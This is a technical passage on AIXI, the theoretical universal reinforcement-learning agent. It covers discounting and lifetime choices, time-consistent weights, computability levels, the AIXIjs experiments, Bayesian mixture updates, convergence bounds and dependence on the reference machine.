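Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and determines how much an early reward counts relative to a late one. If the environment's rewards already have a bounded total, the sum is finite without discounting and the rewards themselves reflect a preference about timing, so no separate discount parameter is needed. A fixed lifetime is a special case of this. If ordinary rewards $r_k$ lie between 0 and 1, an environment can give $r_k/m$ at each step $k$ up to $m$ and nothing afterwards.

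Legg and Hutter discuss the objection that such a bound is unrealistic, since a designer can easily build it into an artificial game such as chess, but the universe may not satisfy it. They reply that reward is an interpretation of the world's condition, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to do the interpreting. The bound would then restrict the goal system. They treat that system as part of the environment for simplicity, and suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as an easy way to enforce the bound. This answers the objection, but it brings back the choice of a time scale, which the designer of the goal system must now make.

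The bound also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. With the one-off reward of (k − 1)/k, the total is always below 1, but acting one step later always earns more. This isn't a problem for Legg and Hutter, because they want to measure how well a given agent performs, and every policy has a finite value. But AIXI is defined as a policy with the highest value, so its definition only works if such a policy exists.

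### Lifetime and computability

A finite lifetime doesn't make AIXI computable. For any one value of m, the best policy is a finite table, so some program can print it, although nobody knows which one. But *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no single program can take m as an input and return the best policy for every m, whichever universal machine one uses.

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then run it and act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes AIXI's actions and 1 at every step after the first deviation. This environment would have some fixed positive weight in ξ. In it, AIXI would receive only zeros and would eventually expect almost no reward from continuing as before. The chance of being in this environment would then make deviating look better, contradicting the assumption that AIXI's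 actions were the best.

Some incomputable problems are harder than others, and Leike and Hutter rank them using the arithmetical hierarchy. Problems at level 1 are computable. Those at level 2 are limit-computable, which means a machine can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. At level 3, the machine would also need an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given ordinary program will halt. Problems at level 4 require an even stronger oracle.

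The levels established for AIXI depend on the lifetime and on how value is defined. The original definition, called iterative, counts only rewards in histories that continue to the end of the lifetime, or forever if the lifetime is infinite. The recursive definition counts every reward as it arrives, even if the environment later stops producing percepts. An infinite lifetime here includes discounting, which keeps the total reward finite.

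| Definition of value | Lifetime | Exactly best policy | Nearly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | finite | level 3 | level 2 |
| Iterative | infinite | level 4 | level 3 |
| Recursive | finite | level 3 | level 2 |
| Recursive | infinite | level 3 | level 2 |

These levels are upper bounds. A policy is nearly best if its value always stays within a chosen margin of the optimum. Accepting such a margin lowers the level by one because exact ties between actions no longer matter.

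Under the iterative definition, an infinite lifetime raises the level of incomputability by one. As one looks further ahead, the estimated value of a policy can rise because new rewards are counted, or fall because a promising history ends. Under the recursive definition, the estimate can only rise, since rewards are nonnegative and the agent keeps those it has already received. A computer can then approximate the value from below, and finite and infinite lifetimes have the same level. Computability is therefore a weak reason to prefer a finite lifetime m if one uses the recursive definition and discounts rewards.

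### Objections to a fixed lifetime

People seldom know an agent's lifetime in advance. Hutter points out that how long they are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs. In the holiday environment, an agent that plans for 110 days has earned nothing by day 10, and its owner might well switch it off. An agent that alternates 2 days of work with 4 days off would have earned 6 by then. If there is a 90% chance that the agent's life ends after day 10 and a 10% chance that it lasts 110 days, the expected reward is 10 for the long stretch of work and 12.7 for the short cycles.

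AIμ could account for the risk of its owner switching it off if μ included that risk. Rewards would stop at shutdown, and m would only have to be an upper limit on the lifetime. AIXI has to estimate the risk without ever having experienced its own shutdown. For an uncertain lifetime, Hutter suggests discounting, which gives later rewards smaller weights.

A second complaint is that any particular m is arbitrary. Hutter agrees, and in the condensed report he says that m would ideally be infinite. But if m is huge, the agent relies on predictions about a future much longer than its past. Hutter's results show that ξ approximates μ well only when the agent has already lived through many more steps than it looks ahead. With m = 1,000, an agent at step 100 has 99 steps of experience and has to plan for 901. The balance reverses only late in life. At step 900, the agent has 899 steps of experience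 and 101 left to plan. Hutter responds that distant rewards may act like random disturbances with little influence on the present choice, but he can prove this only for independent episodes.

The agent is also indifferent to everything after m. At step m it prefers a reward of 1 to a reward of 0.99, even if the first option ruins the world at step m + 1. This doesn't harm the agent if it is no longer running, but people will still have to live with the result. A designer can reduce the danger by making the final reward depend on the condition in which the agent leaves its surroundings, but this only helps if the agent stops at m. If it keeps running, the formula no longer guides it, because the sum has no rewards left and every action scores zero. A larger m postpones this problem and the decline in exploration as the end approaches.

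Hutter was unsure how much the choice of lifetime m matters. He thought it might be of marginal importance as long as m is large and has a short description, and he suggested $2^{2^{16}}$, a number with 19,729 digits. But he also thought it might be a central problem for planning in any AI system. How much it matters depends on the environment. With short independent episodes, $2^{2^{16}}$ works as well as any other large number. In the holiday environment, the best plan for that lifetime starts with about $2^{32768}$ days of work, so an agent that ran for only $2^{32}$ days would work every day and earn nothing.

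## Moving horizons and discounting compared with a fixed lifetime

A designer who cannot justify any particular lifetime can let the last step that counts depend on the current step. Hutter writes $m_k$ for the last step whose reward the agent considers at step k. The agent's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, is then

$$h_k = m_k - k + 1.$$

Three choices of $m_k$ lead to very different behaviour:

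- Fixed last step: $m_k = m$, so the horizon shrinks by one at every step.
- Constant window: $h_k = h$, so the last step that counts always stays h − 1 steps ahead of the agent.
- Growing window: $h_k = \beta k$ for some constant β. With β = 1, the agent looks 10 steps ahead at step 10 and 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000.

Constant windows are common in practice. Many chess programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, because searching to the end of the game would take too long, and use a rough estimate of the value of the last position they reach as the final reward.

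### The agent that never acts

A constant window can make an agent keep changing its plans forever. Suppose the agent has a window of two steps and can collect the earlier one-off reward of (k − 1)/k at any step k. At step 10 it can act for a reward of 0.9, or wait and act at step 11 for 10/11 ≈ 0.909, so it waits. At step 11 the window reaches step 12, where the reward is 11/12 ≈ 0.917, so it waits again. At every step the agent plans to act at the next one, so it never acts and its total reward is 0.

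A longer window does not help, because with h = 100 the agent always plans to act 99 steps later. A window that grows with age also fails. With β = 1, the agent plans at step 10 to act at step 19, and at step 19 it plans to act at step 37.

Lattimore and Hutter use almost the same example in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011; journal version 2014, *General Time Consistent Discounting*). They note that game-playing programs seldom show such serious inconsistency, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

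With a fixed last step of 100, the agent plans at step 1 to act at step 100, and it does so. When the objective is a plain sum of rewards up to a fixed step m, an optimal plan made at step k stays optimal. This is because at a later step j the agent maximises the expected value of $r_j + \dots + r_m$, and any continuation that increased this value would also have increased the expected total from step k.

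This argument fails for a constant window of h steps because the agent maximises a different sum of rewards at each step. At step k, it plans its later actions to maximise the rewards up to step k + h − 1. At a later step j, it also counts the j − k rewards from step k + h to step j + h − 1, which can lead it to choose a different action from the one it planned.

### When plans stay consistent

A horizon is a special case of weighting. Let $\gamma_i^{(k)}$ be the weight that the agent at step k gives to the reward at step i. An agent with a constant window gives the next h rewards a weight of 1 and all later ones a weight of 0. Lattimore and Hutter call the weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent at a later step chooses the actions it had planned earlier. They prove that this is true exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

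$$\gamma_i^{(k)} = \alpha_k\, \gamma_i^{(1)} \quad \text{for all } i \ge k.$$

The agent may rescale all the remaining weights by a common factor, since this multiplies the value of every policy by the same number, but it may not change their ratios. If the ratio of two weights changes, there is a choice between two rewards on which the agent reverses its decision.

This happens, for example, under hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + κd). With κ = 1 and steps of one day, a payment of \$100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and \$110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the \$100 is worth 100 and the \$110 is worth 55, so the agent takes the \$100. Many people report the same reversal, and economists often use hyperbolic discounting to model it.

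The economist Robert Strotz had already shown in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind if weights depend only on the delay. Let $w_d$ be the weight for a delay of d steps. Two rewards that arrive one step apart have delays of d and d + 1 now, and of d − 1 and d one step later. Consistency requires the ratio of their weights to stay the same, so $w_{d+1}/w_d$ must equal $w_d/w_{d-1}$ for every d. Each weight is then a constant factor γ times the one before, so $w_d = w_0 \gamma^d$.

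Many more weightings are consistent if the weights depend on the reward's time step instead. The designer chooses one list $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ at the start, and the agent always gives the reward at step i the weight $\gamma_i$, whatever the current step is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines discounting this way because it is consistent. A fixed lifetime is one such list, with a weight of 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards. A constant window cannot be written as such a list, even if the weights are rescaled at each step, because the reward at step k + h has a weight of 0 at step k and 1 at step k + 1, and no factor turns 0 into 1.

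Inconsistency does little damage when the agent's weights change little over time. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the loss, measured by the agent's original weights. Suppose an agent uses the weights $0.95^i$ but ignores everything 100 or more steps ahead. It is inconsistent, but their bound limits its loss to about 1.2% of the highest possible value. The two-step window does much more damage because a reward goes from no weight to full weight in a single step.

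An agent that knows how its weights will change can also plan around the changes by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent at step 1 gives the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 immediately, which is worth 8, or take 1 and then choose at step 2 between an immediate 3 and a 1 followed by a 3. At step 1, taking 1, 1 and 3 looks best, with a value of 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But at step 2 the agent will give steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1, so it will prefer the immediate 3. By the step 1 weights, that path is worth only 2 + 3 = 5, so the agent should take the 4 at the start.

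They prove that a policy from which no later self wants to deviate exists in every environment where the discounted values behave well enough, though there may be more than one. In their version of the postponing example, acting pays 1/2 at step 1 and 2/3 at step 2. There are two such policies: one acts at odd steps and earns 1/2, and the other acts at even steps and earns 2/3. They take this as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

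### Discounted value and effective horizons

For a fixed list of weights whose sum is finite, Hutter defines the discounted value from step k onwards as a weighted average of the rewards. For a policy π in environment μ, this becomes

$$V^\pi_{\mu,\gamma}(h_{<k}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\, \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{\infty} \gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h_{<k}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_k = \sum_{i=k}^{\infty} \gamma_i.$$

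Dividing by the remaining weight $\Gamma_k$ keeps the value between the smallest and largest possible reward and does not change which policy is best. If the weight is 1 up to m and 0 afterwards, $\Gamma_k$ is m − k + 1, and the discounted value is the average of the remaining rewards, which ranks policies in the same order as their sum. Leike and Hutter use this to cover both finite and infinite lifetimes with a single discount function.

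Weights with a finite sum guarantee a best policy even for an agent that lives forever, if rewards are bounded and the sets of actions and percepts are finite. They also prevent the endless delays of the undiscounted immortal agent. With the weights $0.95^i$, the reward of (k − 1)/k is worth most at step 5, where $0.95^5 \cdot 0.8 \approx 0.619$, so the agent collects 0.8 then. In the holiday environment, the best plan that repeats a fixed cycle is to work for 5 days and then rest for 25.

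Geometric weights can naturally be interpreted as uncertainty about the lifetime. If an agent survives each step with probability γ, it lives to receive a reward d steps away with probability $\gamma^d$, so weighting that reward by $\gamma^d$ gives its expected contribution. But someone still has to choose γ, and Hutter points out that 1/(1 − γ) is as arbitrary a time scale as m. Letting γ approach 1 causes the same problem as letting m go to infinity.

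To compare such time scales, Hutter defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. The table gives his formulas, with examples for an agent at steps 100 and 900:

| Weights | $\gamma_i$ | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, m = 1,000 | 1 up to m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | 451 | 51 |
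| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | $\gamma^i$ | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/(i(i + 1)) | k | 100 | 900 |
| Power, ε = 0.5 | $i^{-1-\varepsilon}$ | about $(2^{1/\varepsilon} - 1)k$ | 300 | 2,700 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(i ln² i) | about k² | 10,000 | 810,000 |

For γ = 0.95, the formula gives 13.5 steps, which the table rounds up. Other definitions give larger numbers for the same agent. Legg and Hutter use 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps. *A Model-Free Universal AI* counts the steps needed to cover all but a chosen share of the weight, which is 90 steps for a share of 1%.

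The effective horizon of an agent with geometric discounting never grows, by any measure. Legg and Hutter find this unacceptable for a theory of universal intelligence, because for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The drawback of a fixed lifetime is that the horizon shrinks, so the agent looks furthest ahead when it has the least experience and becomes short-sighted late in life, when it has learned more.

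Under quadratic weights, the effective horizon equals the agent's age. Hutter recommended these weights in 2006 because they need no fixed time scale, and he compared the resulting horizon to that of people of age k, who seldom plan for more than about the next k years. The weights also match how far ahead the agent plans to how much experience it has, which partly answers the worry that an agent with a huge lifetime must predict a future much longer than its past. However, the agent is short-sighted at the start, since the next reward alone carries half of the total weight at step 1.

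In his 2007 chapter, Hutter treats the growing window $h_k = \beta k$ as qualitatively similar to this kind of discounting. Both make the agent more far-sighted with age, but only the agent with quadratic weights keeps to its plans. In the postponing example, the agent with a growing window never collects any reward. The quadratic agent acts at step 2, because its weights make the reward of 1/2 at step 2 worth 1/12 and the reward of 2/3 at step 3 worth only 1/18.

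### The universal discount

Hutter's chapter favours a discount with a far longer horizon,

$$\gamma_i = 2^{-K(i)},$$

where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number i. The sum of these weights is at most 1, for the same reason that the weights of AIXI's programs have a finite sum. For most numbers the weight is no more than 1/i, but a number with a short description can have a much higher one. Hutter's suggested lifetime of $2^{2^{16}}$ is an example. Because such numbers occur arbitrarily far ahead, some of the weight always lies in the extremely distant future, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

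Hutter prefers this discount because it rules out few others. An environment can have the same effect as a more short-sighted discount by giving smaller rewards at later steps, but bounded rewards cannot compensate for a discount that gives almost no weight to the distant future.

But the universal discount's weights don't fall steadily with time. The agent would rather receive a reward at step 1,000,000 than the same reward at most of the steps just before it, because 1,000,000 is a round number and so is easier to describe. The weights are also incomputable, because K is.

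### Long-run average and discounted value

Discounting and averaging can seem like rival ways to judge an immortal agent, but Hutter's 2006 paper shows that they are closely related. Let $U_m$ be the average reward from step 1 to step m, and let $V_k$ be the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards. If the weights never increase and both limits exist, then

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} U_m = \lim_{k \to \infty} V_k.$$

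The theorem covers every bounded sequence of rewards. He proves it for deterministic environments and says that it can be generalised to random ones.

Sometimes only one of the limits exists. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average approaches 1/2. With geometric weights, the discounted value is 1/(1 + γ) just before each 1 and γ/(1 + γ) just before each 0, so for γ = 0.95 it alternates between about 0.513 and 0.487 forever. The swings are much larger if the rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average still approaches 1/2, but the discounted value swings between values near 0 and 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's effective horizon. With quadratic weights, the discounted value does approach 1/2, because the weights average over many runs at once.

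The discounted value can also converge when the average does not. In the doubling sequence, for example, the discounted value with near-harmonic weights approaches 1/2. Power weights, including quadratic ones, lie on the boundary between the two cases, so either both limits exist or neither does.

The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and every odd step has a weight of 0, the discounted value is always 0 while the average approaches 1/2. The theorem does not apply to the universal discount because its weights sometimes increase.

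It also compares two measures of the same rewards, but does not show that maximising one leads to the same behaviour as maximising the other. An agent with a low discount factor γ may repeatedly choose a small immediate reward when waiting a little would give it a much higher average reward.

### The AIXIjs experiments

AIXIjs is a program that runs small versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. Aslanides (2016) presented it as a teaching and research tool in *AIXIJS*. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) added arbitrary discount functions to AIXIjs and tested them on an approximation of AIμ. They gave the agent the true environment so that learning errors would not affect the results.

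At each step, the agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or choose another action that gave a reward of 1,000 only if the agent chose it six times in a row. Each run lasted 200 steps. Always taking the small reward earned 792 in total, and always working toward the large one earned 33,000.

The agent planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions from simulated futures. The search used 10,000 samples and a horizon of 10 steps for geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 100,000 samples and a horizon of 7 steps for power discounting. Lamont and colleagues detected changes of mind by comparing each action with the plan from the previous step. This method misses actions that contradict only older plans.

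| Discounting | Parameter | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1.0 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power, $i^{-\beta}$ | β = 1.01 | 15,412 | 0 |

At γ = 0.5, the geometric agent switched erratically between the two strategies. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to the search being inaccurate when the options have similar values.

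The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 procrastinated. At every step, it planned to take the small reward once more and then spend six steps earning the large one, so it never started on the large reward. The power agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two strategies, and eventually worked only toward the large reward. Lamont and colleagues attribute this shift to a growing effective horizon.

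However, the hyperbolic and power results do not match the published formulas. A larger κ gives distant rewards less weight, so the agent should be patient at low κ, not high κ. At κ = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 six steps away is still worth about 85. Postponing it by one step would gain 4 and lose about 11, so an exact planner would not procrastinate. The power agent should also have been patient from the beginning, since at step 1 a reward of 1,000 at step 7 is worth about 140. The search or the software's discount functions may have caused these differences. The experiments illustrate procrastination and growing patience, but the argument for consistent weights depends on the proofs.

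### The convention in recent work

Recent papers on AIXI do not share a single objective. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, from February 2026, uses geometric discounting over an infinite future and multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, so that values stay between 0 and 1 when the rewards do:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k}) = (1 - \gamma)\, \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-k} r_i \,\Big|\, h_{<k}\Big].$$

An appendix discusses more general weights. In their broader June 2026 survey, Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI more loosely as maximising expected cumulative reward. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 utility functions include, as a special case, a discounted sum of bounded rewards, which satisfies their continuity condition.

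Discounting over an infinite future makes it easier to prove what an agent eventually learns. Lattimore and Hutter note that such analysis is impossible with a fixed lifetime. But results for a discounted agent do not automatically carry over to one with a fixed lifetime. For example, an agent with geometric discounting needs a γ of about 1 − 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to match the effective horizon, at step 1, of an agent with a lifetime of $2^{32}$ steps. Halfway through that lifetime, the fixed-lifetime agent's effective horizon has halved, while the discounted agent's is unchanged.

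## What it means that the environment is unknown

The agent maximises expected reward, however the rewards are weighted over time, so it needs probabilities for its percepts. AIμ takes them from the true environment, μ. A designer therefore has to specify μ before the agent can choose anything, and each environment needs its own agent. An AIμ for backgammon contains the odds of the dice and the habits of the opponent, and would be no use at chess. AIXI uses ξ instead. The programs in ξ and their weights are the same whichever environment the agent is in, so a single definition covers backgammon, chess and every other environment in the class.

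μ still generates AIXI's percepts, but it affects AIXI's choices only through the history. At step 1 there is no history, so AIXI's first action is the same in every environment. If two environments have produced the same history so far, AIXI takes the same action in both, even where AIμ would act differently in each.

AIXI's policy therefore has two values that can differ. AIXI maximises $V^\pi_\xi$, the total reward it expects, but the policy receives $V^\pi_\mu$ on average. In the toy case with programs of 10 and 11 bits, AIXI went left and expected a total of 5/3. It receives 2 if the shorter program is running and 1 if the longer one is, whereas AIμ receives 2 either way.

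### Chance and ignorance

Hutter also writes μ as a distribution over deterministic environments q. The probability of a run of percepts is then the total probability of the environments that would produce it:

$$\mu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k}) = e_{1:k}} \mu(q).$$

Hutter gives two readings of a distribution μ over environments q. The world may be random, with μ giving the probabilities, or it may be one fixed q, with μ expressing someone's incomplete knowledge of which q it is. The two can also be combined.

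Suppose an agent guesses the result of a coin toss at each of two steps and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. With a fair coin, the sequences HH, HT, TH and TT each have probability 1/4, and the expected total is 1 however the agent guesses. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Only HH and TT are possible. The first guess is right half the time, but the first toss shows which coin it is, so the second guess can always be right and the best expected total is 1.5.

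The same probabilities can describe either chance or ignorance. The first distribution looks like chance, but it would also apply if someone had written down the results in advance and every list was equally likely, which would leave no randomness in the world. The second looks like ignorance, but a factory that stamps two-headed and two-tailed coins at random would also produce it. The agent's best policy is the same whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance, because it depends only on how much earlier percepts reveal about later ones.

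Hutter uses a different letter for each reading: μ describes the true random behaviour of the world, and ξ describes the agent's beliefs about it. (He leaves open whether truly random processes exist, though he thinks quantum indeterminacy comes very close.) So an agent can know μ without knowing what will happen. In the collect-or-search example, AIμ knew that the signal had a probability of 1/2, but it still had to search to find out whether there was one. AIXI would have had to learn that probability as well.

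### What AIXI has from the start

AIXI does not start with nothing. Its definition supplies:

- The sets of actions and percepts. AIXI doesn't know what an action does, but it knows which actions exist.
- The place of the reward in the percept. AIXI knows which number to maximise and has to learn what makes that number large.
- The turn-taking. One percept follows each action, and the environment waits while AIXI chooses.
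- The lifetime m.
- The reference machine U, which fixes the length of every program and therefore its weight.
- The assumption that μ is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities.

Hutter expects no bias from the choice of actions and percepts if the sets are simple enough, such as all strings of $2^{16}$ bits.

Of these assumptions, only the computability of μ restricts how the world may respond once the interface is fixed. Reinforcement learning usually assumes much more. Many of its results require that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. AIXI's class also includes environments in which one wrong action keeps reward low for the rest of the agent's lifetime.

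*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defends the assumption that the environment is computable on physical grounds. Programs can compute what quantum mechanics and general relativity predict, and nothing known so far suggests that the universe is incomputable. A system with finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information and can change state only finitely often per second. The percepts can still be complex. Hutter points out that noise makes the complexity of a camera's images grow in proportion to their number, though the rules behind them may fit into a short program.

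### The mixture and its updates

The mixture ξ is the sum of the candidate environments ν, each multiplied by its weight w(ν), which for AIXI is $2^{-K(\nu)}$. AIXI's class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including all the computable ones.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each environment after a history:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<k}) = \frac{w(\nu)\; \nu(e_{<k} \,\|\, a_{<k})}{\xi(e_{<k} \,\|\, a_{<k})}.$$

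The numerator is the environment's original weight times the probability of the percepts so far in that environment. The denominator is the sum of these products over the whole class, so the updated weights add up to 1. The actions appear only as conditions in these probabilities, so AIXI learns from what its actions lead to, but its choice of actions is not itself evidence about the world.

An agent might face any of three environments, whose programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long and whose weights are therefore 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The agent lives for two steps and can press a button or rest at each step. Resting gives a reward of 0.4 in all three environments. Pressing gives no reward in $\nu_1$, a reward of 1 every time in $\nu_2$, and a reward of 1 only the first time in $\nu_3$. The expected total reward is about 0.94 if the agent presses first and 0.8 if it rests first, so it presses.

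That reward rules out $\nu_1$. The other two environments both assigned it probability 1, so their weights keep the ratio of 1/8 to 1/32, or 4 to 1, and their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5. At step 2, pressing has an expected reward of 0.8 and resting gives 0.4, so the agent presses again. If the true environment is $\nu_3$, the second press earns nothing and the agent's total is 1. AIμ would have pressed once and then rested, for a total of 1.4.

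Noisy environments lose probability gradually. If later presses in $\nu_3$ gave a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, a second reward of 1 would lower the probability of $\nu_3$ from 1/5 to 1/9.

The agent's choice at step 2 is also the one AIμ would make in a world that really did pay 1 for a press with a probability of 4/5. This holds in general. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove that a mixture of environments is itself an environment. For each ν in the mixture, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to the probability of the history before them, so a weighted sum of these environments has the same property. Anything that can plan in a known environment can therefore plan in ξ, and AIXI acts exactly as AIμ would if ξ were the true environment. (AIXI's own ξ complicates this slightly because some of its probability can be missing,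 as a later section explains.)

AIXI needs no separate rule for learning. Its recursion uses probabilities conditional on the history, so its expectations change as percepts arrive. The same would be true of an AIμ whose true environment was ξ.

The same algebra gives the cost of not knowing the environment. For any fixed policy, the value in ξ is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by their current probabilities. For the best policies there is only an inequality:

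$$V^*_\xi(h_{<k}) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<k})\, V^*_\nu(h_{<k}).$$

The right-hand side lets the agent use a different policy in each environment, while the left-hand side allows only one policy for all of them. At step 2 of the example, the left-hand side is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 4/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 0.4 = 0.88. Learning which environment it is in would therefore raise the agent's expected reward by 0.08.

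### Dominance and convergence

Since ξ is a sum and μ is one of its terms, dropping all the other terms gives the dominance inequality,

$$\xi(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\, \mu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}).$$

AIXI uses the weight $w(\mu) = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, a factor that doesn't depend on k. If K(μ) is 100 bits, ξ assigns every run of percepts at least $2^{-100}$ times its true probability, whether the run lasts ten steps or ten billion. Even a slight error repeated at every step would eventually push the ratio below $2^{-100}$, so the bound leaves little room for error over a long run.

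Veness and colleagues turn this into a bound on the prediction errors. At each step, they take the squared difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to each possible percept and add these up over the percepts. This sum is at most the relative entropy of the two predictions, which is the expected value of ln(μ/ξ). Relative entropies of successive steps add up to the relative entropy of the whole run, and by dominance that cannot exceed ln(1/w(μ)). For AIXI, therefore,

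$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{e_k} \big(\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k) - \xi(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; K(\mu) \ln 2 .$$

For K(μ) = 100, the right-hand side is about 69.3, so the expected squared error can be 0.01 or more on at most 6,931 steps, however long the agent lives. The bound does not guarantee that these steps come early, because an environment could behave simply for a million steps and then change its rules.

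The bound holds for every n, so it applies to a finite lifetime as well as in the limit. For a given environment, a longer lifetime gives a tighter bound on the average squared error per step. With $2^{32}$ steps and an environment of a million bits, that average is at most 0.00016. With 1,000 steps and an environment of 10,000 bits, the bound is 6.9, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 2.

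These predictions converge only along the history that the agent produces. Suppose the left door yields 0.6 in two environments, but the right door yields 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The agent gives the first environment probability 1/5 and the second 4/5. As long as it goes left, both environments assign the same probability to every percept, so the agent's probabilities for the two environments never change. It predicts the left door perfectly but continues to expect 0.26 from the right door, even if that door really yields 0.9. This is consistent with the bound, which compares predictions only for the action that the agent takes.

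*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the corresponding result for discounted values. For any policy π that the agent follows, the difference between $V^\pi_\xi$ and $V^\pi_\mu$ goes to zero with probability 1. The agent learns what its own policy is worth, but that may be far less than the best policy would earn. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because tomorrow's weather shows whether any forecast made today would have been right. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof of convergence, and he takes the result only as grounds for hope that AIXI's actions approach those of AIμ.

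All of this requires the true environment μ to be in the class, since otherwise w(μ) is zero and dominance guarantees nothing. A bound can still be useful if the class contains an environment close to μ. Veness and colleagues prove their bound for any environment ρ in the class, with ln(1/w(ρ)) plus the relative entropy between μ and ρ on the right-hand side. Suppose μ tosses a coin whose probability of heads is an incomputable number close to 0.7. No program can compute that number, but one can contain its first ten binary digits, and the remaining error adds about 2.3 to the bound over a million steps. Over a longer lifetime, a program with a few more digits gives a tighter bound.

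Practical versions of AIXI depend on this weaker guarantee. Veness and colleagues replace ξ with a mixture of models that predict from a limited number of recent symbols, and most real environments don't match any of these models exactly. If such a mixture keeps predicting badly, then no model in the class was good.

### Ignorance as ordinary risk

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. AIXI's mixture removes this distinction. In the example, the 4/5 after the first press came from two program lengths and a single reward, but the agent uses it exactly as a gambler uses the known odds of a roulette wheel.

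Many people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities justifies this preference, because red and black would both need a probability below 1/2 in the second urn. An agent that maximises expected reward under a single mixture therefore can't have this preference.

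Hutter's defence begins with the physicist Richard Cox's 1946 result that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability if they satisfy a few plausible rules. Those laws determine how to revise beliefs but not which beliefs to start with. In statistical physics, symmetry can often supply these starting beliefs, but Hutter argues that only Occam's razor is general enough to supply them in every situation. He can also point out that the initial weights matter less and less for predictions along the actual history.

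A more cautious agent could rank policies by their worst case. At step 2 of the button example, it would rest, because pressing might give no reward. But this rule can't choose between policies when applied to AIXI's whole class of environments. After any history that AIXI considers possible, the class contains an environment that fits the history and gives no reward from then on, whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst case. To use the rule, someone would have to exclude environments from the class, and that choice needs as much justification as a choice of weights.

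So the objection shows that some of AIXI's expectations have little basis, but it doesn't provide a better rule for an agent this ignorant. The weak basis matters most for early decisions that can't be undone. If the agent can test an expectation without giving up much reward, a poor starting weight does little harm.

### The reference machine

The weights also depend on the machine U. Another machine might need 5 bits for $\nu_2$ and 3 bits for $\nu_3$, the reverse of the lengths in the button example. Pressing first would then have an expected total of about 0.785, because a first reward of 1 would probably come from $\nu_3$, which gives no second one. Resting twice gives 0.8, so the agent rests and never finds out whether the button works. If the true environment is $\nu_2$, the agent with the first machine receives a total reward of 2, while the agent with the second receives 0.8.

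Hutter says that AIXI depends only slightly on the choice of universal machine U, since changing U changes program lengths by at most a constant. This is a fair answer for prediction. If the constant is 100 bits, the new machine may favour a wrong environment by a factor of up to $2^{100}$. If the true environment makes each percept twice as probable as the wrong one does, 100 steps are enough to cancel that factor, and 100 steps are a negligible part of a lifetime of $2^{32}$ steps.

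The answer is weaker for an agent that acts, because it gets the evidence only if it takes an action to which the two environments respond differently. In the button example, the machines differ by only two bits, yet the second agent never corrects its weights because it never presses the button. Other machines can give priors that block learning altogether, as a later section describes.

### Worlds that contain AIXI or its equals

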